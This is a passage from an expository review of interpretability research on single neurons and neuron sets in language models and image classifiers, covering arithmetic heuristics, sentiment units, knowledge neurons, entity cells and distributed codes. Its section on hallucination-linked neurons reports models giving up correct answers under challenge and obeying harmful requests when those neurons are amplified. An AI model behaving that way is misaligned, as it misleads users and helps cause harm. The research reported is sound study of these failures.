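The list of important neurons also changes with the operator. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, which makes the lists sound more separate than they are. The figure appears to come from comparing two operators at a time. On average, 54 percent of the neurons that appear on at least one of the two lists appear on both. Two lists of 3,200 neurons would therefore share about 2,240, or 70 percent of each list.

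### How a neuron gets a heuristic label

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activations of the top neurons for every pair of operands from 0 to 300 and grouped the patterns into five types.

| Type of heuristic | When the neuron fires | Does it cover 226 − 68? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Yes: the result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Yes: the first operand is even |
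| Pattern | The digits of an operand or the result fit a template | Yes: the second operand ends in 8 |
| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | No |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | No: division only |

Researchers distinguish direct heuristics, whose output vectors promote the fitting answers, from indirect ones, which are single-operand neurons that seem to supply information to later layers. Ablating an indirect heuristic can affect the answer only through other neurons, and the numbers its output vector promotes give little idea of what the effect will be.

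The labels come from the overlap test with a threshold of 60 percent. If $k$ prompts fit a heuristic, the algorithm compares them with the $k$ prompts that activate the neuron most. For direct heuristics, it first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the score its output vector gives to the correct answer, so a neuron that fires on the right prompts but promotes the wrong numbers doesn't qualify.

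The 60 percent standard is harder to meet for some labels than for others. About 9 percent of subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron with no preference for that range would reach an overlap of about 9 percent by chance. But half of all prompts have an even first operand, so the chance overlap for that label is 50 percent, and a neuron with only a slight preference for even numbers could pass.

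Each neuron also has many chances to match a pattern. The modulo type alone has 83 versions for the result, from "even" to "leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 15", and one neuron can receive several labels. Neuron 9208 in layer 31, for example, has three labels for addition: results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300, and results with a 5 in the tens place. The ten numbers it promotes most strongly form a single range, from 250 to 259.

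Using this procedure, Nikankin and colleagues assigned at least one label to 91 percent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator. The other 9 percent are also among the most influential neurons, but their activation maps have no recognizable pattern. The earlier test of whether 200 neurons per layer are enough did not use the labels, because it kept the top neurons regardless of what they responded to. It therefore supports a claim about a set of neurons, but the claim that simple heuristics produce the answers needs separate evidence.

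### How 158 comes out ahead

The prompt "226 - 68 =" shows how such neurons could produce an exact answer. In the first MLP block, at each number's own position, neuron 7101 fires for numbers above 100, including 226, and neuron 8969 fires for numbers ending in 8, including 68. Attention heads bring information about both numbers to the equals sign, where neuron 360 in layer 16 responds to a second operand ending in 8. The numbers this neuron promotes most, such as 369, 271 and 761, have no evident connection to the answer, so it is probably an indirect heuristic. Eight layers later, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of the answer, 158, and its neighbours. These neurons' patterns all fit the problem, but the experiments did not trace connections between them.

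Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the contributions add up in no particular order. Suppose that some neurons add 0.5 to every answer between 150 and 180, others add 0.5 to every answer ending in 8, and others add 0.5 to every answer with a 5 in the tens place. Then 158 receives 1.5, the highest total, although no neuron responds to 158 alone. Numbers that match two of the patterns, such as 157, 168 and 258, receive 1.0, and the rest receive less.

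This toy version needs every kind of neuron. Without the range neurons, 158 ties with 58, 258 and 358, and without the last-digit neurons, it ties with other numbers in the 150s. If Llama-3-8B had no more coverage than this, removing any one relevant kind of neuron would ruin its accuracy on the problems that kind covers.

### Removing one heuristic at a time

Nikankin and colleagues tested this directly. For each heuristic, such as "the first operand is even", they sampled 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it and 100 that don't. They then set every neuron labeled with that heuristic to zero and counted how many answers were still right.

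On prompts that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of "29% out of 95%". That leaves 66 percent of answers correct if the figures are percentage points, or about 67 percent if the loss is a proportion of the original 95 percent. The starting value is a little puzzling, since a sample of correctly answered prompts should start at 100 percent, but it hardly affects the conclusion. The average heuristic is responsible for somewhat under a third of the correct answers on its own problems, in the limited sense that removing its neurons makes those answers wrong.

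For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on prompts that fit the heuristic than on other prompts, as expected if the labels are roughly right. This is evidence for the third premise of the neuron argument, that the model uses these neurons in the task. The results also count against one kind of neuron being the whole explanation, because removing every neuron of one kind across 16 layers usually leaves the model able to solve most of the problems that fit that heuristic.

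Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the loss is only partial. First, some heuristics have low recall. A neuron labelled for even first operands might not activate when the first operand is 226, so ablating it would not affect accuracy on that problem. Second, each prompt fits several unrelated heuristics. When the range neurons are ablated, neurons for remainders and digit patterns still raise the logit of 158, which is often sufficient to keep it the highest.

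Low recall means the label is too broad, so a better description might pick out a smaller set of problems with a greater loss. But if several heuristics work on one prompt, the loss would be partial even if every label were perfect. The average doesn't show how much each of these two reasons contributes.

Some neurons have more than one label, which also complicates the result. Ablating the addition neurons for "5 in the tens place" also ablates neuron 9208, which belongs to two range heuristics. Some of the damage attributed to one kind of heuristic may therefore come from disrupting another, so the 29 percent could overstate what one kind contributes by itself.

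### Removing the heuristics that match a problem

In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues chose the neurons separately for each prompt. They listed the heuristics that fit the prompt's operands and correct result, then ablated the neurons with the highest classification scores for those heuristics, up to a fixed number. For "226 - 68 =", these would include neurons for even first operands, second operands ending in 8, and results between 150 and 180.

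Ablating neurons from heuristics that fit the prompt lowered accuracy much more than ablating the same number from heuristics that don't. The pattern held in all four models and was strongest in the Llama models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer (about 450 in total) brought accuracy close to zero.

This is the strongest evidence for the bag of heuristics, because Nikankin and colleagues used only the labels to choose which neurons to remove. They looked up which patterns each prompt fits and didn't have to measure each neuron's effect on it. If the labels were unrelated to what the neurons do, choosing neurons this way would work no better than choosing them at random.

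The comparison group somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A neuron whose heuristic doesn't fit a prompt will often be nearly inactive on it, so setting it to zero removes almost nothing. The experiment therefore shows that the matching neurons matter more than mostly inactive ones. A harder test would be to ablate an equal number of neurons that are just as active but have unrelated labels.

Ablating one heuristic removes the same neurons on every prompt and leaves the others in place, while ablating by prompt removes a different mix each time, chosen with the help of the correct answer. The large effect of ablating by prompt means that a modest number of neurons provides most of the support for any one answer, as Yu and Ananiadou found for one-digit sums. It doesn't mean that a few hundred neurons account for all of subtraction, since the next problem uses partly different neurons.

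### Why some answers are wrong

An account of how a model gets its answers should also help explain its errors. Nikankin and colleagues considered whether a prompt fails because it matches too few heuristic neurons, or because it matches enough of them but gets too little support from each.

In a comparison of 50 prompts that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, the failed prompts matched more heuristic neurons on average. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which the model fails because too few heuristic neurons match the prompt. The heuristic neurons' total contribution to the logit of the correct answer, calculated from each neuron's actual activation on the prompt, was slightly higher for the prompts that the model solved.

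They conclude that the main cause of failure is weak promotion of the right answer. The evidence is thin, because the difference was slight and the sample small. The measurement also covers only support for the right answer, not support for its rivals. As in the example of ten equal neurons, an answer wins only if it has more support than its nearest rival, and the neurons that support 158 can also support 168. The number of neurons whose descriptions fit a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will solve it, since together they may still give the right answer too little support.

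Nikankin and colleagues also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first with good arithmetic performance, to step 143,000. The finished model's heuristics appeared gradually. On average, those already present at a checkpoint accounted for 79 percent of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at that checkpoint. Ablating the neurons that matched a prompt greatly reduced performance throughout, so an earlier, unrelated method seems unlikely, at least after step 23,000. Deng et al., in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, likewise conclude that models learn multiplication as a series of increasingly complex shortcuts rather than as an algorithm.

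### A fixed set of 320 neurons

If removing neurons lowers a model's accuracy, those neurons matter, but most errors reveal little about what the neurons did. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to produce specific wrong answers. If certain neurons promote results ending in 6 and others promote results ending in 7, altering both groups should change the model's answer to "120+16=" from 136 to 137.

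They first ranked the neurons in the second half of Llama-3-8B with the patching measure that Nikankin and colleagues used, and kept the 320 with the highest average effect on addition, about 0.14 percent of the neurons in those layers. Setting all 320 to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 percent, while doing the same to 320 random neurons left it at 92.1 percent.

This set was the same for every addition problem, unlike the sets matched to a prompt. It is a tenth the size of the list of 3,200, yet ablating it removes nearly all of the accuracy. Few results show more clearly that a small set of neurons is necessary for an ability. The result doesn't show that the 320 are sufficient, because Du and colleagues did not ablate everything else. Random neurons are also a lenient comparison for neurons picked for their large effects. Some of the damage could also occur because zero is an unusual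 activation for these neurons, a problem that grows with the number of neurons changed at once.

Du and colleagues matched each neuron's most activating prompts to digit patterns in the result, such as "ends in 6" or "has a 3 in the tens place", with the usual threshold of 0.6. Only 66 of the 320 neurons got a label. The contrast with 91 percent is partly due to their shorter list of patterns, which left out ranges, remainders other than the last digit, and everything about the operands. Even so, about four fifths of the neurons this model needs for addition had no label for any digit of the result.

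Still, a linear classifier that read the activations of all 320 neurons predicted each digit of the result with over 90 percent accuracy. Du and colleagues used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. To change a final 6 into a 7, they set the top 50 neurons for 6 to zero and the top 50 for 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7.

Averaged over all pairs of digits, this worked in 81.4 percent of cases for the ones place and 68.1 percent for the tens place. For the hundreds place it worked in only 39.0 percent, even with 100 neurons per digit. Results varied widely by pair. Changing a final 8 to a 7 succeeded 99.9 percent of the time, but changing a final 9 to a 4 succeeded only 21.9 percent of the time. Digits far apart were often harder to exchange, which Du and colleagues tentatively connect with a helix-shaped representation of numbers. The method was less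 reliable in other models, averaging 49.4 percent for the ones place in Llama-3.2-3B and 42.3 percent in Llama-3-70B.

Targeted errors are more informative than a general collapse. The average activation for "ends in 7" comes from many sums with different results, so it holds little information about any particular answer except its last digit. When the model then answers 137, the rest of the network must have supplied the 13. This suggests that the neurons for one digit can be changed without rebuilding the whole answer. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes groups of neurons for separate digit positions.

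Du and colleagues also used the method to correct the model's errors, fixing 213 of 388 sums with a wrong last digit. The procedure requires knowing the right digit in advance, so it doesn't make the model better at arithmetic, but it shows that intervening on a few dozen neurons can correct many errors.

To find out why the top-ranked neurons work so well, they measured how clearly each neuron separates one digit from the rest:

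$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mu_{\text{signal}} - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{signal}}$ is the neuron's average activation on results with the digit in question, $\mu_{\text{noise}}$ is its average over the other digits, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the corresponding variances. The high-ranking neurons tended to have higher ratios, but ranking neurons by this ratio alone gave clearly worse control than ranking them by the classifier's weights, which take all 320 neurons into account jointly.

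The ratio may also explain why so many neurons had no label. A neuron can distinguish sums ending in 7 by activating at a characteristic level on them, even if that level is below its maximum. Labels based on a neuron's most activating prompts miss this information.

### The same calculation in words and code

All these experiments used bare expressions like "226 - 68 =", so a neuron that seems to help the model subtract might only help it handle strings in that format. Naganna and colleagues tested this by giving three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy varied with the format. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4 percent of multiplications written as symbols, 96.9 percent as code and 65.3 percent as word problems.

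For each format and operator, they shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect quickly, and then measured the shortlisted neurons' effects by actually patching them. The three formats' lists shared the largest fraction of their neurons when each list contained the top 50 to 100 per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. In Llama-3-8B, the shared set contained 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operator.

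Naganna and colleagues then ran the usual keep-only and knockout tests. In the keep-only test, they replaced all the other neurons from layer 16 upward with their averages. Keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's for addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division improved more slowly. In the knockout test, ablating only the shared neurons made faithfulness fall quickly, but ablating random sets of the same size had little effect.

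Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, but the baseline for the score ablated them, so the keep-only scores partly reflect work those components do, such as reading the word problem. The comparison with random neurons corrects for this, since circuits built from random neurons kept the same components and scored much lower. The results support crediting the shared neurons with a large share of the late MLP computation, but not of the whole model's.

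The researchers also tested problems that a model solves in one format but fails in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, which repaired over 97 percent of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. In division, activations from word problems repaired about 90 percent of failures, while activations from code gave more variable results, which got worse as the researchers copied more neurons. About 50 neurons per layer were enough for addition and subtraction, and copying random neurons repaired almost nothing.

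Naganna and colleagues conclude that a failure in one format reflects a different state of the same neurons, not a separate circuit. The repair supports this. But a neuron's activation depends on its inputs, so if the shared neurons are in the wrong state on a symbolic problem, the cause lies in the attention heads and earlier layers or in other late neurons that feed them. Listing what the shared neurons respond to would therefore not explain why the model failed.

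The labels were less stable than the neurons. Naganna and colleagues ran the labelling algorithm separately on each format and compared the labels by family, ignoring exact numbers, so "result between 150 and 180" and "result between 200 and 230" both count as "result range". Only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same label families in all three formats. The rate was 53.9 percent for addition and 20 to 25 percent for the other operators.

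These rates are far above chance, which would give 5 percent for addition and at most 2.4 percent for the rest. A neuron with the families "result range" and "result modulo" for symbols but only "result range" for code has an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap over all pairs of formats was also considerable, at 0.75. Most neurons thus keep part of their description when the wording changes, and a minority keep all of it.

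Some of this instability may come from the labelling method, since a small change in activations can add or remove the label of a neuron near the 0.6 threshold. Other neurons received no label in any format, including 190 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 344 of the 768 for division. These neurons were influential enough to be selected in all three formats (symbols, code and words), but they fit none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

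## Single neurons for sentiment, facts and other abilities

Arithmetic may be a hard case for the single-neuron claim, because the model has to pick one answer out of hundreds of similar ones. Classifying a review as positive or negative involves only two options, and the best-known single neuron in a language model comes from that task.

### A unit that predicts sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next character. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. Such a network reads a text in order and summarizes what it has read in a set of numbers, called units, of which this one had 4,096. One unit separated positive from negative reviews. A classifier that only checked whether this unit was above a threshold correctly labeled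 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the one unit contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

That doesn't follow, because the other 4,095 units might hold much of the same information. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested this by training new classifiers on four sets of reviews, with and without the unit.

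| Units the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on one dataset accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them were more accurate than the sentiment unit. The unit is therefore close to sufficient for classifying reviews, but it isn't necessary.

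Both results come from probes, so they show what the network encodes and not necessarily what it uses. Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the classifier after each deletion, so it could learn to rely on other units, and the language model always ran with the sentiment unit intact. The causal evidence comes from another experiment by Radford and colleagues, who held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1, though some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This supports the third premise, that the model uses the unit. Neither experiment measured how much worse the network predicts text without the unit, so the fifth premise, that the unit accounts for a large share of performance, remained untested.

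The label "sentiment of the review" may also overstate what the unit represents. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test example in the Stanford data, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word did little harm, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30 percent. This test used the network's whole final state, so it doesn't isolate the sentiment unit, but it suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on the sentiment of the last few words.

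### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added by the length of the block's total output, and averaged this ratio over the words that contained the answer. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise the false answers, with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

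The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new trivia questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The figures in parentheses are for classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons.

| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 neurons | Trivia | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
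| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so two in 100,000 is about nine neurons. It is striking that nine neurons can predict errors 70 percent of the time, although in this model they did worse than random neurons on invented things. The list is short partly because the penalty makes the classifier drop any neuron whose information it can get from another, so it would return a short list even if thousands of neurons carried the same signal.

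To measure causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and counted how often a model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, with an average slope of about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points, as seems likely, switching the neurons off would lower the rates by 2 or 3 points and tripling their activity would raise them by 5 or 6. In some models the rates didn't change linearly, and in the smallest one the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

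As with any probe, accurate prediction doesn't show that the neurons cause the errors. They might only respond to unfamiliar names, for example. The H-Neurons do have some influence, but a change of a few points is small compared with their predictive accuracy. None of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong, so they don't show what share of hallucinations these neurons cause. Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control.

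The experiments also undermine the second premise, that the label describes most of what the neurons do. Neurons selected for false trivia answers also affect whether the model obeys harmful requests, and Gao and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode a general tendency to comply. *GKnow* (2026) reports a similar problem with gender: ablating the 10 or 50 neurons most responsible for a model's stereotyped predictions also changed its predictions where gender was a matter of fact. Removing those neurons to reduce bias would therefore damage some correct knowledge.

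### One class and the overall average

An average can also hide a large effect on a few inputs. This was the main issue in a 2018 disagreement about image classifiers, where a "unit" usually means one filter applied across the whole image.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond to one class of image matter more than other units. They measured a unit's selectivity as

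$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1. They then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the network's total error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network for the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 dataset, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations built on highly selective units may be misleading.

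Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

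These numbers are compatible because, when every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the drops in the classes. Suppose a network has ten classes and an accuracy of 80 percent on each, and a researcher removes one of two units:

| Accuracy on | Intact network | Without unit A | Without unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% |
| Each of the other nine classes | 80% | 80% | 75% |
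| All images | 80% | 75% | 75% |

Removing either unit lowers overall accuracy by 5 points, even though unit A is crucial to one class and irrelevant to the rest, while unit B matters slightly to every class. With 365 classes, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points. Similarly, the subtraction neuron for results between 150 and 180 covers about 9 percent of subtractions, so even if removing it made half of those answers wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only 4.5 points.

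Looking for the worst-hit class among 365 is risky because, with 200 test images per class, accuracy on some classes will drop by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by rotating the layer's coordinates at random and removing single directions from the rotated version, where chance drops were just as likely. The largest drop in any class was smaller for these directions than for real units. In the real network's last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

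Zhou and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity predicted its importance when they measured importance by the damage to the worst-hit class. When they measured overall accuracy instead, selective units mattered less, as Morcos and colleagues had also found.

This is good evidence that a single unit can account for a substantial share of a narrow ability. It is weaker evidence that one unit explains all of even that ability, since removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on bedrooms by only 15 points, and the rest of the network's success with them depends on other units. As with addition, a small set of units accounts for much more of the performance than any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost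 no difference.

### Knowledge neurons

A fact is about as narrow as an ability gets, so it's a natural place to look for large effects from few neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied how BERT fills the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each MLP neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer:

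$$\text{Attr}(n) = \bar h_n \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar h_n)}{\partial h_n}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar h_n$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has a given activation. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value. Since only this neuron varies, the total is $P(\bar h_n) - P(0)$, the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

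For each fact, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top neuron on most of several differently worded prompts. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The average is less informative than it looks, because they adjusted the required share of prompts until it fell between two and five.

Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation lowered it by only 1.47 percent. Some effect was expected because the score used to select knowledge neurons already measures the loss from zeroing each one. The size of the effect is more useful to know, and it is moderate. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 and could easily remain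 the model's first choice.

The neurons were fairly specific to individual facts. Two facts of different types, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09 neurons on average, compared with 1.23 for two facts of the same type. Some of the neurons for "Dublin is the capital of Ireland" therefore probably help with other capitals too.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, even though the search hadn't used them. It had the same effect on "scattered", which often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect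 which words tend to occur together, and "plural" is only an approximate label for it.

Editing these neurons clearly shifted the probabilities, but it changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests on facts, in which the knowledge-neuron method replaced the model's answer between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use and that the rest of the model determines the final choice. The low rate of changed answers is a more serious problem for the fifth premise than whether such patterns should be called "knowledge", which is partly a dispute about words.

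A recent replication also casts doubt on the neurons' specificity. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' method to 20 prompts in one late layer and found eight neurons that each ranked among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts. If the neurons stored separate facts, the top neurons for prompts about Paris and Jupiter should differ. Zeroing the top 20 also raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. This is odd because the method's formula implies that zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score lowers that probability. The 20 neurons may interact strongly, or the replication may have ranked them by absolute score. *Darkness Visible* interprets them as switches that push the model toward common function words, while the fact itself arrives through attention. Twenty prompts and one layer are a small basis for a general conclusion,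 but the result shows that a neuron can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

### One neuron for a person or place

The strongest evidence for single neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), in which Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for the subject of a fact instead of the fact itself. They searched for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

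They ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After standardising each activation against 399 general prompts, they ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where $z$ is the standardised activation. A neuron scores highly if it is far from its usual level and stays there whatever the prompt asks about the person. The top neuron became the candidate cell. For 200 well-known entities in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99 percent of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

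Neuron 10941 in layer 2 is the neuron for Barack Obama. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale that uses unfamiliar names as the baseline for no knowledge. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidate neurons, 131 passed a similar test, in which changing the neuron clearly reduced recall for its own entity without generally breaking the model.

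This intervention is stronger than ablation. Multiplying by −3 makes the block subtract three times the vector it would normally add, so later layers receive a strong signal against Obama, whereas zeroing would only remove the usual signal. The experiment shows that the neuron can block recall, but the model might still perform quite well if the neuron were set to zero.

The test of sufficiency was more demanding. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then activated a single neuron at that position and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions.

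| What the model received at X | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right cell | 63.3% |

For 41 of the 79 entities, one neuron was enough for the model to identify who the question was about. Using the top five neurons raised this to only 42. The evidence therefore supports the single-neuron claim for these entities in this model.

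The success rate covers only the 109 of 262 questions that the model answered correctly, by the same standard, when it saw the real name. The researchers also chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, with factors as high as 200, and they note that this makes the result optimistic. The cells worked much less reliably in other model families, including Llama and Mistral, so the finding may reflect Qwen more than language models in general.

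A cell also performs only the first step of recall. Neuron 10941 identifies Obama, and later layers must supply his wife, birthplace or party. Similarly, the state-to-capital neuron that Arora and colleagues scaled had a large effect on one step of a longer computation. Neuron 10941 passes the sufficiency test because everything after it is intact, much as the late neuron in the Nobel example relied on the attention head before it.

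The labels are mostly convincing. The search found the same neuron for most misspellings of Obama's name, another for various forms of "FBI", and another for the name of Paris in several languages. But the search requires only that a neuron respond consistently to one entity, not that it stay inactive for all others. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, which is reasonable. Troy and Helen of Troy also share one, which suggests that it responds to the word "Troy" and not to a particular person or city.

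### Spelling, one letter at a time

Spelling resembles factual recall because a word's letters are fixed, and it resembles arithmetic because the model has to produce them in order. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3-8B a few examples and then had it write out a single token, such as "libert", letter by letter. The model spelled 94.41 percent of the tokens correctly.

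They used Dai and colleagues' score on 1,000 tokens to find the neurons responsible for each letter position. A neuron counted for the third position, for example, if it scored in the top 1 percent for at least 75 percent of the tokens. Such a neuron is unlikely to represent a particular letter, because the third letter differs from word to word. It more likely helps with something common to all the words, such as keeping track of the position or writing a single letter after a space.

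Hiraoka and Inui then ablated the 100 most influential neurons for each letter position. Ablating the neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy modestly, while ablating those for the third letter onward reduced it considerably more. They suggest that the model begins a word with a broad, shared set of neurons and relies on more specialised ones later.

Two other findings in their study help explain the difference. The first letter had the longest list of neurons, so removing 100 of them took out a smaller fraction. A small classifier could also identify the first letter more than 80 percent of the time from the token's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, but did progressively worse on later letters. The modest loss is weak evidence that the first-letter neurons do little, because other parts of the model may be able to supply the same letter. If so, the fourth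 premise fails and ablation understates what these neurons normally contribute.

The larger losses are also hard to interpret, because the experiment compared the positions only with one another and included no random neurons or other tasks for comparison. Some neurons matter to almost everything a model does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons, some of them in attention blocks, whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights does much less damage. Ablating keystone neurons would ruin a model's spelling, arithmetic and grammar together, so someone who measured only spelling could mistake the damage for the loss of a spelling mechanism.

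## Distributed representation of numbers across groups of neurons

A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 can't by itself identify 158, so other neurons have to narrow the answer down. Researchers described this kind of arrangement decades before large language models existed.

### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared two ways for a network to represent a set of things. In a local representation, each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. One distributed scheme assigns each unit a set of things, and the active units together identify the one thing that belongs to all their sets. The toy account of how 158 scores highest works this way, so a bag of heuristics is a distributed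 code in the original sense.

Such codes need fewer units than local codes. A local code for the whole numbers from 0 to 999 takes 1,000 units, while a code with one unit for each digit in each place takes 30. Hinton and colleagues also showed that broadly tuned units can give a precise result. Suppose a network uses 100 units to locate a dot on a square. With a local code, each unit covers one cell of a 10-by-10 grid, so there are ten distinguishable positions from one side to the other. If the units instead cover large overlapping circles, each with a radius of a fifth of the square's width, a line across the square passes through about 40 circles. The set of active units changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle, so there are about 80 distinguishable positions. This method fails when many dots are present at once, because the set of active units doesn't show which dot activated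 which unit.

Training doesn't force a network to use either kind of code. Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that training specifies a network's desired outputs but not the values of its hidden units.

It is easy to confuse the claim that many neurons take part in a task with the claim that no neuron carries the value alone. Suppose a network has to store a number from 0 to 7 in neurons that are either on or off:

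| Code | Neurons | Effect of losing one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per number | 8 | One number is lost, and the other seven are unaffected |
| Three copies of each of those neurons | 24 | Nothing is lost |
| One neuron per binary digit | 3 | Every number becomes confusable with one other |
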